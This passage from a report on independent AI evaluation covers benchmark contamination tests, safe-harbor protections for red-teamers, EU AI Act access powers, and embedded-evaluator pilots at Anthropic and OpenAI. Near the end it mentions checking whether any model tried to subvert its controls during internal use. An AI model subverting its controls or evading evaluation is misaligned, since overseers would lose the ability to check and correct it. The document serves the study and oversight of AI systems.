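| OpenAI had them | 5 | 28 | 18% |
| Held out | 10 | 20 | 50% |

If the model had memorised the answers in training, it should have done better on the first group. It did much worse and failed on 23 problems whose solutions OpenAI had. This is strong evidence against wholesale memorisation. Epoch AI found no evidence of over-fitting, which here means doing well only on familiar problems.

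A smaller advantage is harder to rule out, because the two groups contain different problems. If the groups were equally hard and OpenAI had no advantage, the model would do this much better on the held-out group only about 2 per cent of the time. OpenAI's 28 problems may therefore be harder, which could hide some benefit from access. If OpenAI had not had access, the model might have solved only three of them instead of five.

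A model whose developer has seen none of the problems would be a better comparison. If it showed about the same gap between the groups, difficulty would probably explain the gap. If its gap were clearly larger, OpenAI's model might have had some help on the 28. With so few problems, distinguishing these possibilities would take results from several models.

The comparison also can't detect advantages that carry over to new problems. Seeing 28 problems could help a developer collect similar training material, which would raise the score on both those problems and the held-out ones. Epoch AI ran this test on the ChatGPT website, so the held-out problems passed through OpenAI's servers. They remain a fair test for later models only if OpenAI doesn't train on them.

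GPT-5.4 Pro also did better on the held-out problems in Tier 4, solving 55 per cent of them and 25 per cent of the rest. In Tiers 1 to 3 it did worse on the held-out problems, solving 42 per cent of those 53 and 52 per cent of the 237 whose solutions OpenAI had. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. The difference in Tiers 1 to 3 has a margin of error of about 15 points, so the model's true score on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had could be anywhere from 5 points lower than on the others to 25 points higher. OpenAI also had the text of all 290 problems in those tiers, so the comparison could reveal only a benefit from having the solutions.

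### Permission to test

An evaluator who tries to break a model's safeguards can look like an attacker, so the developer may suspend the account in the middle of the test. The developer's terms of service may also forbid the attempt. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for this work if the researchers test in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find.

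A developer's promise not to take legal action against genuine researchers would remove a real deterrent, particularly for people without a university's lawyers behind them. But a criminal can also claim to be testing. Registration in advance would help to identify genuine researchers, although it would also alert the developer to the test. The promise wouldn't protect a tester from claims by anyone else, such as a stranger whose computer is damaged by an agent.

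The European Union can compel access. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 92, its AI Office may evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to assess compliance when the developer's documents are not enough to establish it. The Commission may request access through an API or other technical means, including the source code, and may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A developer that refuses access can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

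These powers belong to the regulator, and they don't give universities or journalists the right to test a model on their own initiative. The Act also mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, so it may not cover a model that an American company uses only internally. The evaluators working inside American developers have so far relied on the developers' consent.

### After the pledges of September 2026

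On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The companies then had to agree on terms with the evaluators. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes the main dispute, which was over information that a company regards as a trade secret but that can be essential for assessing a model's risks.

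Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had begun this work, separately from the assessment of research speed. OpenAI followed on 16 November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that analyses the insides of models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give some of the terms, and the differences are substantial:

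| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Much like Anthropic's own risk assessors, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Agreed claims, models and periods | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
| Publication | No veto; METR can publicly dispute redactions | Own conclusions; OpenAI can redact evidence | Editorial control, with redactions; nothing on internal-only models |

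Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators but rightly argues that these arrangements fall short of Altman's pledge. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with broader access in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details.

Some evaluators at Anthropic also have different terms from METR's. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish.

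Transluce will examine at least one internal-only model, but the public report can cover only released models. The full findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could act on a warning that isn't made public.

Interviews have limits too. At OpenAI, Apollo can speak only to authorised employees whom OpenAI chooses, though Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo can't publish what those employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

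Employees may also hesitate to speak. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a CNBC report reposted by Formosa Deportiva. OpenAI disputes their account. Whoever is right, a lack of complaints from staff may not mean that an evaluator has nothing to worry about.

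Companies have some reason to worry about the security of outside evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its API keys in March and used it to run up charges on public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR found no sign that the attackers had got any sensitive information, but treated both incidents as near misses. An evaluator with access to several developers would be an attractive target, because one break-in could expose secrets from all of them.

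Information could leak to rivals even without an attack. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from evaluators partly because they may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. The METR team inside Anthropic works separately from METR's other staff, including those on other projects with Anthropic.

These concerns justify company laptops, background checks and some redactions, but not hiding a finding because it is embarrassing. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold information from Apollo Research for that reason alone. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that the developer write down its safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or disprove them. One claim in Apollo's pilot is that no model has tried to subvert its controls during internal use. Even if OpenAI redacts the transcripts,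 readers will see whether Apollo confirmed that claim, rejected it or lacked the access to decide.
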